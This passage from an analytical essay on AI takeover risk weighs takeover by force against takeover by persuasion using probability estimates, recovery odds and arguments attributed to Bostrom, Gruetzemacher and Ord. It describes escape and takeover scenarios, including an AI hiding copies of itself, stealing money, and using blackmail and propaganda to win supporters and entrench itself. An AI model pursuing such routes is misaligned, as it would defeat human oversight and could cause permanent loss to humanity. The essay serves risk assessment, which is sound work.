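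| | Chance of takeover | Chance of no recovery | Chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Persuasion | 2% | 50% | 1.0% |
| Persuasion, if recovery is easier | 2% | 40% | 0.8% |

With a 50% chance of no recovery, persuasion is the greater risk even though it is much easier to undo. At 40%, it is the smaller risk. The two routes are equal at 45%, since 2% × 45% is also 0.9%. Which risk is greater can therefore depend on a few percentage points in a number that nobody knows accurately.

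The ranking can also change with how much value each outcome loses. If permanent rule by persuasion would keep a fifth of a free world's value, while permanent rule by force would keep none, then persuasion's 1.0% counts as only 0.8%, and force comes first again.

This formula leaves out the harm done by takeovers that people do reverse. Bostrom's reasoning suggests that the omission hardly matters if future lives count as much as present ones. He puts humanity's potential on Earth alone at 10¹⁶ lives or more. A war that killed a billion people, followed by a full recovery, would take a ten-millionth as many. On that view, the expected harm depends almost entirely on the chance of permanent loss. People who give much less weight to lives in the distant future would have to count the immediate deaths too, which would usually raise the priority of preventing takeover by force.

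Bostrom also warns that a reassuring analysis may simply be wrong. Suppose the evidence suggests that people would fail to reverse only 5% of takeovers by persuasion, but there is a one-in-five chance that the analysis has a serious flaw. If it does, the true figure is 50%. The overall estimate is then

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%

Most of that 14% comes from the possibility of error. That possibility matters here because the reassuring evidence comes from human rulers and short experiments, and it may not apply to an AI.

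### Whether persuasion should count for less

The case for treating takeover by persuasion as recoverable is that it leaves intact the people and infrastructure that a recovery needs. Bostrom remarks that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse of civilisation must explain why people would never rebuild it. It seems fair to ask anyone who predicts permanent rule by persuasion to explain why no later generation would come to doubt it. Even in the generation the Nazis indoctrinated most heavily, most people did not hold extreme views half a century later.

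Gruetzemacher treats manipulation of humans as a highly uncertain method of attack, and draws on security research suggesting that an AI forced to rely on it would run a significant risk of failure or detection. This is a reason to lower the probability that a takeover by persuasion would succeed, but not the probability that a successful one couldn't be undone. Using it to lower both would count the same evidence twice.

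The argument against treating takeover by persuasion as less serious is that nobody may want to reverse it, especially if the AI renews its influence every day. An intact country could then strengthen the AI's position, since all its engineers and officials would be working for the AI.

There may also be little time. Suppose opponents have the same chance h of reversing the takeover in each year until the AI can do without human supporters, and no chance afterwards. If that takes t years, then

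probability of no recovery = (1 − h)^t

If opponents have a 10% chance of succeeding each year, they will fail about 35% of the time over ten years and 81% of the time over two. In the example above, where the two routes were equal at 45%, persuasion would be the greater risk if the AI needed less than about seven and a half years to replace people with machines. The more easily people abandon a belief, the higher h is, but if machines can replace people quickly, the short t can cancel that advantage.

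The discount is therefore reasonable only if opponents would have enough time to use their advantage. It is strongest for an AI that would need human workers and soldiers for decades, and weakest for one that used persuasion mainly to gain a few months without interference. Gruetzemacher describes a brief period after an AI escapes when it is capable but has no backup infrastructure, so people could still stop it fairly easily. An explanation that convinced people only for those few months might do more permanent damage than propaganda that kept them loyal for twenty years.

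### When one takeover uses several routes

Some would reject the ranking because a real takeover could combine several routes. Ord gives an example in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020). An AI hides thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers, takes over millions more and steals money from bank accounts. It recruits people using the money, blackmail and propaganda. It might then manipulate world leaders, develop new weapons, or have its human followers use weapons of mass destruction to cripple everyone else.

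No single recovery figure suits such a plan, and judging it only by how reversible its persuasion is would miss most of the danger. The hidden copies would make the AI hard to remove, the propaganda might make people less willing to try, and the weapons could kill those who tried.

Adding up the risks by route also counts combined takeovers twice. Suppose there is a 1% chance of takeover by persuasion alone, 1% by force alone and 1% by a plan that needs both. The total is 3%, but persuasion plays a part in 2% and force in 2%, so adding the two gives 4%. A single average for persuasion would hide the difference between takeovers by persuasion alone and combined ones. If people fail to reverse 20% of the first kind and 90% of the second, the average is 55%.

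The routes are still worth distinguishing as stages of one takeover. An AI that has gained only supporters is easier to remove than one that also has weapons, even if it plans to get weapons later. If it does get them, its earlier persuasion may have caused a permanent loss, even though that persuasion could once have been undone.
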